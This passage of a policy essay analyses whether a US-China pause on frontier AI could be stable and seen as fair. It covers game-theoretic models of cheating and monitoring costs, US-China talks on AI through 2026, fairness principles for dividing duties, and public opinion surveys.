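Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain that year. Most of this evidence is American or British, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In the example, China's belief matters more than America's once the harm exceeds 1.35, because the United States, as the leader, is already willing to pause. The model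 gives both states the same belief, and Roussel and colleagues expect different beliefs to change the results.

### How long a pause would be worth keeping

Even if both governments gained by signing, one might later gain by cheating. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, and those 12 months are the time available to detect a secret programme and respond. Gan adds a game in which both governments must pay for the monitoring.

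Each government gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time. If the rival responds in time, the race resumes and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the rival has about a 32 percent chance of responding in time, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

Each government gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so neither will pay more than that to monitor the pause. At the cost Gan assumes, adequate monitoring takes 0.86 of this gain at the start. But the follower's catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on, and monitoring has to be more intensive when there is less time to respond. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time would be down to 6.9 months and monitoring would cost the full 1.5. From then on, both governments would rather race.

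The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would remain worthwhile until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the pause would never start. If the treaty also required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors could verify this, the pause would last until month 25.5.

Gan derives the payoffs from the values he gives to survival and to control over AI, and acknowledges that no evidence guides those values. He also runs the model with the much larger risks of the scenario it is based on, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than resume the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, which makes the leader's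 threat to resume it believable. A pause can therefore be supported only between months 6.1 and 10.4, so the governments would have to keep it for half a year before either had a reason to comply.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that observed a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, because the follower slows down once it has nobody ahead to learn from. If only the final result mattered, the United States would have more time to respond than the model allows. This would be less reassuring if a temporary lead had military value.

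### What happens if a treaty closes the compute gap

Several terms that would attract China, such as an equal ceiling or chip sales, would also narrow the American lead in compute. Gan calculates how a narrower lead would affect a pause. The follower starts six months behind in every row of the table.

| Follower's own research capacity (leader = 1) | Months to catch a leader that has just paused | Last month in which the pause is worthwhile |
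|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 6.0 | Never |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring a follower with equal compute would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither government would do that much monitoring at the assumed cost. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. Even that estimate is generous, because the last two rows assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and it would catch up sooner if it still learned.

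The main example may overstate the present gap. Given the model's diminishing returns, a capacity of 0.13 corresponds to less than 2 percent of the leader's compute. China's share of roughly a tenth would give it a capacity of about 0.32. That falls between the second and third rows, where a pause stops being worthwhile after 2.5 to 8 months. The comparison is rough because a country divides its chips among many companies and uses, but it suggests that the United States should not count on 18.9 months, even under a treaty that gave China no extra chips.

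In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, two equally capable states would both be willing to pause together once they put the cost of losing control above 1.59, well below the 3.56 that the trailing state required in the earlier example. Between 1.59 and 8.86, they would still need to trust each other, because a mutual race is also stable. Narrowing the gap could therefore make China more willing to join a pause, but it could also shorten the time the United States would have to catch it cheating.

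The United States could avoid much of this problem by offering China a reward that it could not use for secret training. Gan finds that a pause lasts longer when the follower has more to gain from it. If the follower expects 55 percent of the control over AI instead of 50 percent, the pause remains worthwhile until month 25.7 instead of month 18.9. If it expects only 40 percent, the pause ends after 2.9 months.

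A payment would work in a similar way. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2 if it keeps the pause and nothing if it cheats. The follower's payoff from complying rises to 2.7 and the leader's falls to 2.3. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the pause would remain worthwhile until about month 26. A payment of 0.3 would be too much, because the leader would then be the one with a reason to cheat.

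Money, lower tariffs or rented compute would suit this purpose, while chips that China could keep would be the worst choice.

Restrictions on the follower have the opposite effect from chip sales. In Gan's model, the follower catches up in 12 months. Cutting its own research speed by a quarter raises that to 13.5 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. American export controls and better security at American laboratories could therefore make a pause easier to sustain, although the controls also give China a grievance to raise in negotiations.

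### What the two governments have agreed so far

Washington and Beijing have discussed AI repeatedly since 2024, but they have not agreed to limit their frontier models. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, China reportedly pushed back against the chip controls. It may have wanted concessions in return for restraint, as the country that is behind might, or it may have wanted the chips with no intention of restraining itself. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

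President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the newly announced dialogue channels would achieve.

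By September, AI had become part of the trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and US teams discussed it during their economic and trade consultations, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Combining the talks makes it easier to exchange an obligation on AI for a concession on tariffs or chips, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the talks on AI.

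The September visit produced the first standing arrangements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes both in almost the same words. The main difference is that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese list still calls it AI.

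Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the leaders ended their meetings without a formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The two September undertakings on AI are the same for both countries. Both governments will talk, and both may use the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But two days before the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

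An option to send warnings is also much weaker than a duty to send them. If the governments later made warnings compulsory, the United States would probably have to disclose more under the same rule, because it has more frontier developers and so more incidents.

The trade terms from September were less symmetrical. Each side would lower tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods, but the White House also announced that China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, with no matching American purchase. China's list of eight outcomes doesn't mention the coal. So the two governments can accept unequal commitments, at least in trade, and each can choose which ones to publicize at home. Being selective would be harder with an AI treaty, because both legislatures would read the text.

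Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they would draw up an action plan for strategic stability. BigGo Finance, a news site, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. Until they agree on one, it will be hard to say which systems the guardrails cover.

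Bessent was more specific about what the two leaders agreed on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said in an interview that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The terms are again the same for both countries, and they give up little if neither was planning to hand such decisions to machines. An inspector would also have great difficulty checking compliance.

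The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. So the United States was not offering better chips in return for the new commitments. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relationship.

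The next opportunity is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). Trump says that Xi will attend (RIA Novosti, *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 5 December 2026). The two leaders still have to finish the tariff cuts and decide the future of their trade truce, which expires in January, so they will have less time for AI.

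These talks can't show which model is right, because neither government has yet proposed a limit that would require it to give up much. Equal duties have been easy to agree on while they were this light.

### The case against a treaty

American opponents of a moratorium usually argue that it would help China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which warned that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to build superintelligence. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to a treaty under which Alibaba would also have to stop.

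In Gan's model, the cheapest adequate monitoring would deter China from cheating after it signs, provided China weighs the odds as the model assumes. If China cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. To cut its chance of success at the start of the pause to 10 percent, each government would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A senator who distrusts Beijing would care more about this higher figure. Monitoring would have to become far cheaper before a treaty could satisfy someone who expects China to cheat regardless of the odds.

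Inspections could also expose secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. Gan's monitoring cost includes resources but not this danger, so it is probably too low.

Aarne and Petrie's chips could confirm that a company had followed the rules without revealing its models. Both sides would have to trust the hardware, so each could supply one of the chip's two security processors, and the chip would lock if the processors' results differed. Each side could also build the protective casing around the other's chips, because it would have a strong incentive to make that casing hard to open.

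Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that existing commercial designs would probably not be secure enough for this. Chips that enforce the rules would also create a new danger, because a government that found a way around the controls could build a large lead while its rival's chips remained restricted. If the chips only reported violations, the rival could respond at once, but both governments would then have a great deal of unrestricted compute with which to race.

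Bessent instead argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. A lead may well help stop a Chinese cyberattack, but it does nothing to prevent an accident with an American model. The strength of his argument therefore depends on which danger is larger. His argument also doesn't rule out every treaty, since some limits would leave most of the American lead in place.

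### Signs that China would negotiate

Supporters of a treaty, including MIRI, think China may be more willing to accept one than critics assume. At Britain's 2023 AI summit, China signed a declaration warning that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries over AI would be dangerous. The next month China signed the Paris AI summit's declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

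Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Judging by public statements alone, Washington currently looks more reluctant than Beijing.

But these statements commit China to very little, since none of them would stop a Chinese company from training a more capable model. A country that is behind also has a reason to support restraint in general, because rules that slow the leader help it catch up. China does not endorse every such document, however. In September 2024, it declined to support a non-binding blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, backed at a conference in Seoul.

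A better sign would be an offer by China to accept some burden, such as limiting the size of its own training runs to a set number or letting foreign inspectors visit a data centre. American officials could test China's willingness without giving up much by proposing a small version of either measure, with the same duty for the United States, before discussing any reward.

Chip access may have become a weaker reward for China since Geneva. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips, though he thinks they are probably many years behind. He has an interest in presenting American policy as a success, and Beijing may be discouraging purchases to support its own manufacturers. But if he is right about the orders, China would accept less restraint in return for chips of this quality than it might have in 2024. Washington would have to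 offer better chips, which would leave it less time to respond to cheating, or find something else that Beijing wants.

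## Whether unequal duties would be seen as legitimate

A treaty can leave both governments better off and still fail because people in one country think it is unfair to them. Governments usually defend unequal duties by citing each country's contribution to the problem, its capacity, its needs, the size of its sacrifice or its consent. On frontier AI, these grounds would justify very different duties for the United States and China.

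### What each ground would require

Climate negotiators can measure a country's contribution to climate change by adding up its emissions. The harm an AI treaty would try to prevent has not happened yet, so negotiators would have to estimate each country's contribution to a risk. If the main danger comes from the most advanced systems, the United States contributes more, because its developers are ahead and it has about ten times as much compute as China. If the danger comes from the spread of capable models, China may contribute more, because its developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

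Capacity is also a reason to ask more of the United States, which has the larger economy at market exchange rates and more compute. But China is second on both measures, so unlike most countries, it can't claim to lack the means. The result depends heavily on how negotiators measure capacity. The table uses rounded figures to show how the two countries would split a hypothetical $100 million inspection bill.

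| Basis for sharing the bill | United States ($ million) | China ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Present stock of AI compute | 91 | 9 |
| National income at market exchange rates | 61 | 39 |
| United Nations budget formula, 2025–27 | 52 | 48 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| National income adjusted for price differences | 43 | 57 |

The United Nations formula for dividing its regular budget starts from national income, gives poorer countries a discount and caps the American share. It assigns 22 percent to the United States and 20 percent to China. Both governments have accepted it, although the United States is often late to pay.

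Basing duties on need would favour China, where income per person is about a sixth of the American level. *MAD problem* (2026), an article in The Economist, reports that Chinese experts tend to view AI as a key to economic growth. This need is a good argument for letting China run more AI in hospitals and factories, but a weaker one for letting it train more dangerous models, since existing models could do much of this work. No American government would sign a treaty that divided the present stock of 11 units equally per person, because China has about four times as many people and would get about 8.8 units, leaving the United States 2.2.

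Equal sacrifice can favour the United States, because cutting both countries' compute by the same percentage would preserve its lead. Equal treatment could also mean that both governments gain equally from the treaty. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, the follower expects to do much worse in a race than the leader does, so it gains more from an agreement. To equalise the gains, China would have to pay the United States about 40 percent of the agreement's value to China. This reverses the usual argument that the stronger country should carry the heavier burden.

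A duty can be fair simply because the state freely accepted it, so relying on consent avoids having to choose between these principles. The Paris Agreement relies on this idea. But consent is a weaker justification when it is given under pressure, and the United States already restricts China's access to chips. If Washington offered to loosen those controls in return for a Chinese promise, critics in Beijing could call the deal coercion.

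Each government can therefore find a respectable principle that reduces its own duties. Research on climate change suggests that people do choose principles that favor them, often without noticing.

### Which rules Americans and Chinese consider fair

*A Fair Share* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2010; final version 2013) reports a late 2009 survey of 909 Americans and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities. Respondents had to assume that the world would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60 percent, and then chose between pairs of rules for sharing the cost. Each rule came with a price for the respondent's household, so the researchers could work out what people would pay for the rule they preferred.

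The table shows the share of the world's cost that each rule would assign to countries like the United States and to countries like China. The last two columns show how much more or less a household would pay per year for that rule, compared with the average of all four.

| Rule | Cost share, US group | Cost share, China group | Value to Americans | Value to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 67% | 18% | −$9 | +$141 |
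| Equal emissions per person | 55% | 38% | −$22 | −$78 |
| Income | 47% | 29% | +$9 | +$90 |
| Current emissions | 42% | 40% | +$22 | −$154 |

Chinese respondents ranked the rules exactly by cost to China, with the cheapest first. Americans nearly did the same for the United States, but they ranked equal emissions per person below the rule based on past emissions, which would have cost their country more. Americans with a university degree favoured the cheapest rule for the United States more strongly than other Americans did.

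Chinese households would pay about $295 a year to replace their least favourite rule with their favourite, but only about $100 a year for the 60 percent cut. For American households, the figures were $44 and $340. Carlsson and colleagues acknowledge that some Chinese respondents may have doubted that the government would collect the money. Even so, the result suggests that the Chinese public could care more about how duties are divided than about the size of the benefit.

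Both groups ranked income second, so a rule based on ability to pay might be a reasonable compromise for sharing the costs of an AI treaty, though it would not settle who may train which models.

These preferences could reflect different national ideas about fairness or a bias towards one's own side. To separate the two explanations, Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Behind the veil of ignorance*, recruited 332 American students in Pittsburgh and 292 Chinese students in Beijing. Each student divided the cost of solving a shared problem between a rich party that was growing slowly and a poorer one that was growing fast. Some students read that the parties were the United States and China and that the problem was climate change. Others read about two unnamed countries that needed a dam, or two farmers who had to divert a stream. The economic figures were the same in all three versions.

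| Version | Share for China or its equivalent, according to Americans | According to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, climate change | 41.7% | 26.3% |
| Country A and Country B, dam | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Farmer A and Farmer B, stream | 37.9% | 34.8% |

When respondents did not know the countries' names, the gap of 15 percentage points nearly disappeared. Among Americans who did know the names, those who called themselves very patriotic assigned China about 13 points more of the cost than other Americans did, other things being equal.

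Kriss and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from bias and not from cultural differences about what is fair. That goes a little too far, because the versions without names also left out climate change. A Chinese student can legitimately ask the United States to pay more because it has emitted far more carbon, and an American student can just as legitimately point to China's current emissions, but neither reason applies to a dam. The bias may lie in which facts each student considers relevant. Still, it is encouraging that students in both countries divided the cost almost identically when they had only incomes and growth rates to go by.

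Professional negotiators show a similar pattern. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) calculated what four fairness rules would cost the European Union, the United States, Russia, and the developing countries including China. It also surveyed people who worked on climate policy about which rules each party supported. Of the roughly 1,500 people contacted, 230 replied.

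For the European Union, the ranking of the rules by perceived support matched their ranking by cost exactly, but the match was looser for the United States. About 61 percent of respondents thought the United States strongly favoured equal percentage cuts from current emissions, while only 30 percent thought it favoured sharing costs by income. According to the calculations, sharing by income would have been much more expensive for the United States at the incomes of the time, but the cheapest rule by 2020, because developing countries would have grown much richer. Few respondents lived in the United States, so these answers mostly reflect how others saw its position.

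A government may judge a rule by the burden it would impose today, even if the rule would later benefit that government. Washington might now reject a rule that bases duties on each country's compute, and later regret it if China overtook the United States.

Treaty design can also change how many people support an agreement. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Bechtel and Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States hypothetical climate agreements that differed in cost, cost sharing, membership and enforcement. Support rose when an agreement cost less, shared the cost by a familiar fairness principle, included more countries and set a small penalty for missing targets. In the United States, changing several features together raised support from 29 to 47 percent. All four countries are rich and Western, so the experiment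 is weak evidence of how Chinese citizens would respond.

### What the public thinks about AI agreements

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules. The rules put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, people chose a rule that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than one that prioritised innovation. This preference was strong in the United States, but in China it was too weak to be statistically significant.

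People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two dominant AI powers are reluctant to give up a competitive advantage. The heaviest duties would therefore fall on the two countries whose publics are least enthusiastic about international rules.

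An earlier survey of students at leading Chinese universities also found lukewarm support for a pause. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that 43 percent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 35 percent supported one.

American voters seem more willing to slow down. In April 2026 a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But accepting a general risk of falling behind is easier than approving a treaty that visibly gives China better terms.

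None of these surveys varied how an agreement would divide duties between the United States and China. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by adapting Lundgren and Tallberg's method. People in both countries would choose between treaties with equal limits, equal percentage cuts, later dates for China or closer inspection of the United States. Kriss and colleagues' approach would also work, with half the respondents reading about unnamed countries. Until someone runs such a survey, the climate studies are the best guide to how the public would react, though they concern a danger that most people find easier to picture.

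Americans also disagree about which country is "the leader" and would therefore bear a heavier duty. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 36 percent of American adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent considered the two about equal, and a third were unsure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll in which clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries put China ahead.

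If an American government accepted the heavier duty because the United States was ahead, it would have to persuade many voters that this was true. Voters who believed that China led would see the treaty as a concession to the stronger side.

### China and the memory of the unequal treaties

Chinese schoolchildren learn about the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on China from the 1840s. After losing the First Opium War, China signed the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842. The treaty required China to cede Hong Kong Island to Britain, open five ports to trade and pay 21 million silver dollars, while Britain owed nothing comparable. Later treaties limited China's tariffs and exempted foreigners from Chinese courts. The United States obtained that exemption for its citizens in 1844 and gave it up only in 1943. Foreigners also ran China's customs service for decades.

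Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that this history has made Chinese officials wary of agreements that could slow the country's development or lock it into second-tier status. He also said that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior partner. According to the article, some in China fear that American labs use safety concerns to control the technology, or that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain Chinese secrets.

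In *View From Beijing*, Zhao (2020) described a long-standing Chinese suspicion that arms control is something strong countries impose on weak ones. He argued that American threats to outspend China in an arms race reinforce this view. An AI treaty would probably raise the same suspicion if Washington presented it as a way to stay ahead.

These objections are more to inferior status than to different duties. China demands unequal duties in nuclear arms control, and it could defend an AI treaty that required more of the United States as a continuation of that position. It would find it much harder to defend a fixed ratio that kept its compute at a tenth of America's, or regular American inspections of Chinese data centres without Chinese inspections in the United States. Such inspections would invite comparison with the foreign-run customs service.

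Public opinion on trade suggests that many Chinese expect to deal with the United States as an equal. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a late-2025 survey of 2,506 adults, in which 57 percent expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement, 29 percent expected major American concessions, and only 5 percent expected major Chinese ones. Forty percent preferred that China respond to American restrictions on chip exports by limiting exports of rare earth metals, while 4 percent preferred negotiation. These views are about trade rather than AI, and the government shapes much of what the public hears about the United States. It could probably persuade the public to accept a moderately unequal AI treaty if it wanted to, but it could also use public anger as a reason to refuse one.

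China has become less insistent on lighter obligations in trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives developing countries special treatment, such as more time to carry out an agreement, and lets members decide whether to claim developing status. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations, a step the United States had demanded for years.

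China gave up little that it already had, since it kept its developing-country status and its rights under existing agreements. But the decision is evidence that Beijing can move towards equal duties when it chooses the moment and can present the move as a contribution to world trade. By contrast, it had refused to be reclassified under the Montreal Protocol when the United States proposed it. An AI treaty that required China to accept heavier duties as its capacity grew would have a better chance if China could announce the step itself, before a deadline both governments had agreed on.

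### Equal terms in the United States

The Senate's past demands for equal terms differed. In 1972 it objected to lower limits for the United States than for its rival. In 1997 it objected to a climate treaty with no limits for developing countries. In 2022 it accepted later deadlines for China but rejected China's status as a developing country.

A common ceiling on compute would satisfy both the Jackson amendment of 1972 and the Byrd-Hagel resolution of 1997, even if the United States had to cut more to reach it. A treaty that limited the United States at once and China ten years later would satisfy neither. Inspecting American data centres more closely than Chinese ones is a less clear case, because the Senate could accept the same limit for both countries and still resent the unequal inspections.

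A president could avoid a Senate vote by joining through executive action, as President Obama did with the Paris Agreement. But China would have less reason to make a lasting concession if the next president could easily leave.

Many American voters care about leading in AI, though fewer than the rhetoric in Washington might suggest. Pew Research Center found that 43 percent of Americans consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The share was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30. A treaty that ended the American lead in compute would therefore divide the parties, and it would need votes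 from both to win Senate approval.

Compensation in chips would be especially hard to defend. In May 2026 American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked 1,000 people whether the United States could do business with private Chinese companies without helping China's military. Seventy percent chose the answer that the Communist Party controls both, so anything that helps one can also help the other. Even among Democrats, 64 percent chose it.

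Some American specialists would avoid the problem by keeping export controls out of the talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) instead recommends a modest exchange of technical best practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks. This would be easy to defend in Congress because neither side would owe the other much. But it would stop Washington from offering relief from those controls, one of the main rewards it could give China for accepting a real limit.

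American distrust also concerns China's motives. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former official in the Biden administration, told The Economist that China's stated worries about AI safety are performative and meant to make the Americans look bad. Unequal duties are easier to accept when the other side's promises seem sincere. If many Americans share Fedasiuk's view, they will expect only the United States to keep its word, even under a well-balanced treaty.

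### Other countries

The United States and China together have about 90 percent of the world's computing power for frontier AI, according to The Economist, and officials in Washington prefer to deal with Beijing directly. Two governments can negotiate faster than 190, but the other governments may not accept the result.

In 2024, a United Nations advisory body compared seven international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none. China presents itself as the champion of these countries. In 2024 it led a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Premier Li's 2025 call for a global framework with "broad consensus". Beijing would have to explain a private bargain with Washington, because it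 would fit poorly with that position.

Other countries' objections would depend on whom the treaty limits. If it restricts only the United States and China, other countries have no duties and gain some safety, so they would mainly complain about having no say. If it bans frontier training everywhere while two governments decide when to lift the ban, it creates two classes of state, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. India refused to join that treaty largely because it considered the division discriminatory, and it would probably object to a similar one for AI. MIRI's draft is open to this criticism because the United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council.

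Access to AI is the other main concern. In its plan for global AI governance, China calls on the West to share AI technology with poor countries. A ban on publishing the weights of advanced models would undermine that aim, because a university in Kenya can now download a capable Chinese model for free. Cheap access to models run in data centres abroad could make up for some of this loss, but the company running them or its government could cut users off.

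Xiao (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, argues that the United States and China should help build AI capacity through training, infrastructure and open-source projects while respecting each other's sovereignty and "development path". This would give other countries a reason to support a bilateral treaty. But "development path" is vague enough to cover almost any exemption China might want.

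Richer countries have more ways to press their claims. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates plan to invest more than £100 billion in AI and have made access to American chips central to their talks with President Trump. A country with its own AI industry, even a modest one, is harder for the United States or China to pressure.

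Other countries' cooperation would also matter for practical reasons. They could rent out data centres to companies escaping a limit at home. They also control much of the chip supply, since a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. These governments would have less reason to enforce the rules if they thought the United States and China had written them to benefit themselves.

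### Making unequal duties easier to defend

An equal end point is probably the most useful feature for making unequal duties seem legitimate. If the United States had 10 units of compute and China had 1, a shared ceiling of 5 would require the United States to halve its stock while allowing China to increase its own fivefold. Beijing could say that it had not accepted a lower rank, and American senators could point out that the limit was the same for both countries. But many Americans would dislike even a limit they recognised as equal, because they want their country to stay ahead.

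An expiry date can make a lower limit tolerable for a while, and China has accepted temporary disadvantages before. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it agreed to stricter terms than other members had. A special rule let other members restrict surges of Chinese imports for 12 years, and it ended on schedule in 2013. Another provision made it easier to impose anti-dumping tariffs on Chinese goods judged to be priced too low, and part of it expired in 2016. The United States and the European Union disagreed with China about what the expiry required and kept their methods for calculating these tariffs, so China filed complaints against both. An AI treaty would need to state exactly which obligation ends and what replaces it.

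A treaty could base unequal duties on a published criterion instead of naming either country. For example, it could require any state with more than 5 units of compute to accept monthly inspections and to pay for them in proportion to its stock. These duties would apply only to the United States today, and to China once it passed 5 units. Using a criterion would also avoid an argument about which country leads, which many people get wrong.

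Kriss and colleagues' experiment suggests that people agree more easily on a rule when they don't know which side it will favour. The United States and China know their current positions, but they could adopt a formula that takes effect several years later, when neither can be sure of being ahead. This works only if the future is uncertain. At Kyoto in 1997, China's emissions were already expected to grow.

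The criterion for ending a limit also needs support in both countries. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they fear and which ways of reducing them look most promising. He expects mostly contradictory answers at first, but thinks the survey could reveal unexpected agreement. Either government would find it harder to dismiss the criterion as the other's invention if experts from both countries had helped write it.

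The two countries could also accept reciprocal duties of different kinds. In nuclear arms control, Zhao argues that China will take American proposals seriously only if the United States offers to limit weapons in which it is stronger, such as missiles launched from aircraft and ships. On AI, the United States could accept closer inspection of its largest training runs and China could stop publishing the weights of its most capable models, so that each gives up something that worries the other.

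Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, proposes a milder exchange. Both governments would promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and each would then work with the nuclear-armed states it can influence, China with Pakistan and the United States with India. The tasks would differ, but neither would clearly be the inferior role.

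Research on climate policy offers some evidence that visible reciprocity helps. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, a 2022 follow-up to Bechtel and Scheve's work, found that people are more willing to support costly measures when other countries also act. But voters would have to believe that the other side's duty was comparable to their own, and an inspection is as hard to compare with a ban on publishing as warheads were with launchers in the SALT I debate. It would therefore be safer to add different duties to a common ceiling than to replace the ceiling with them.
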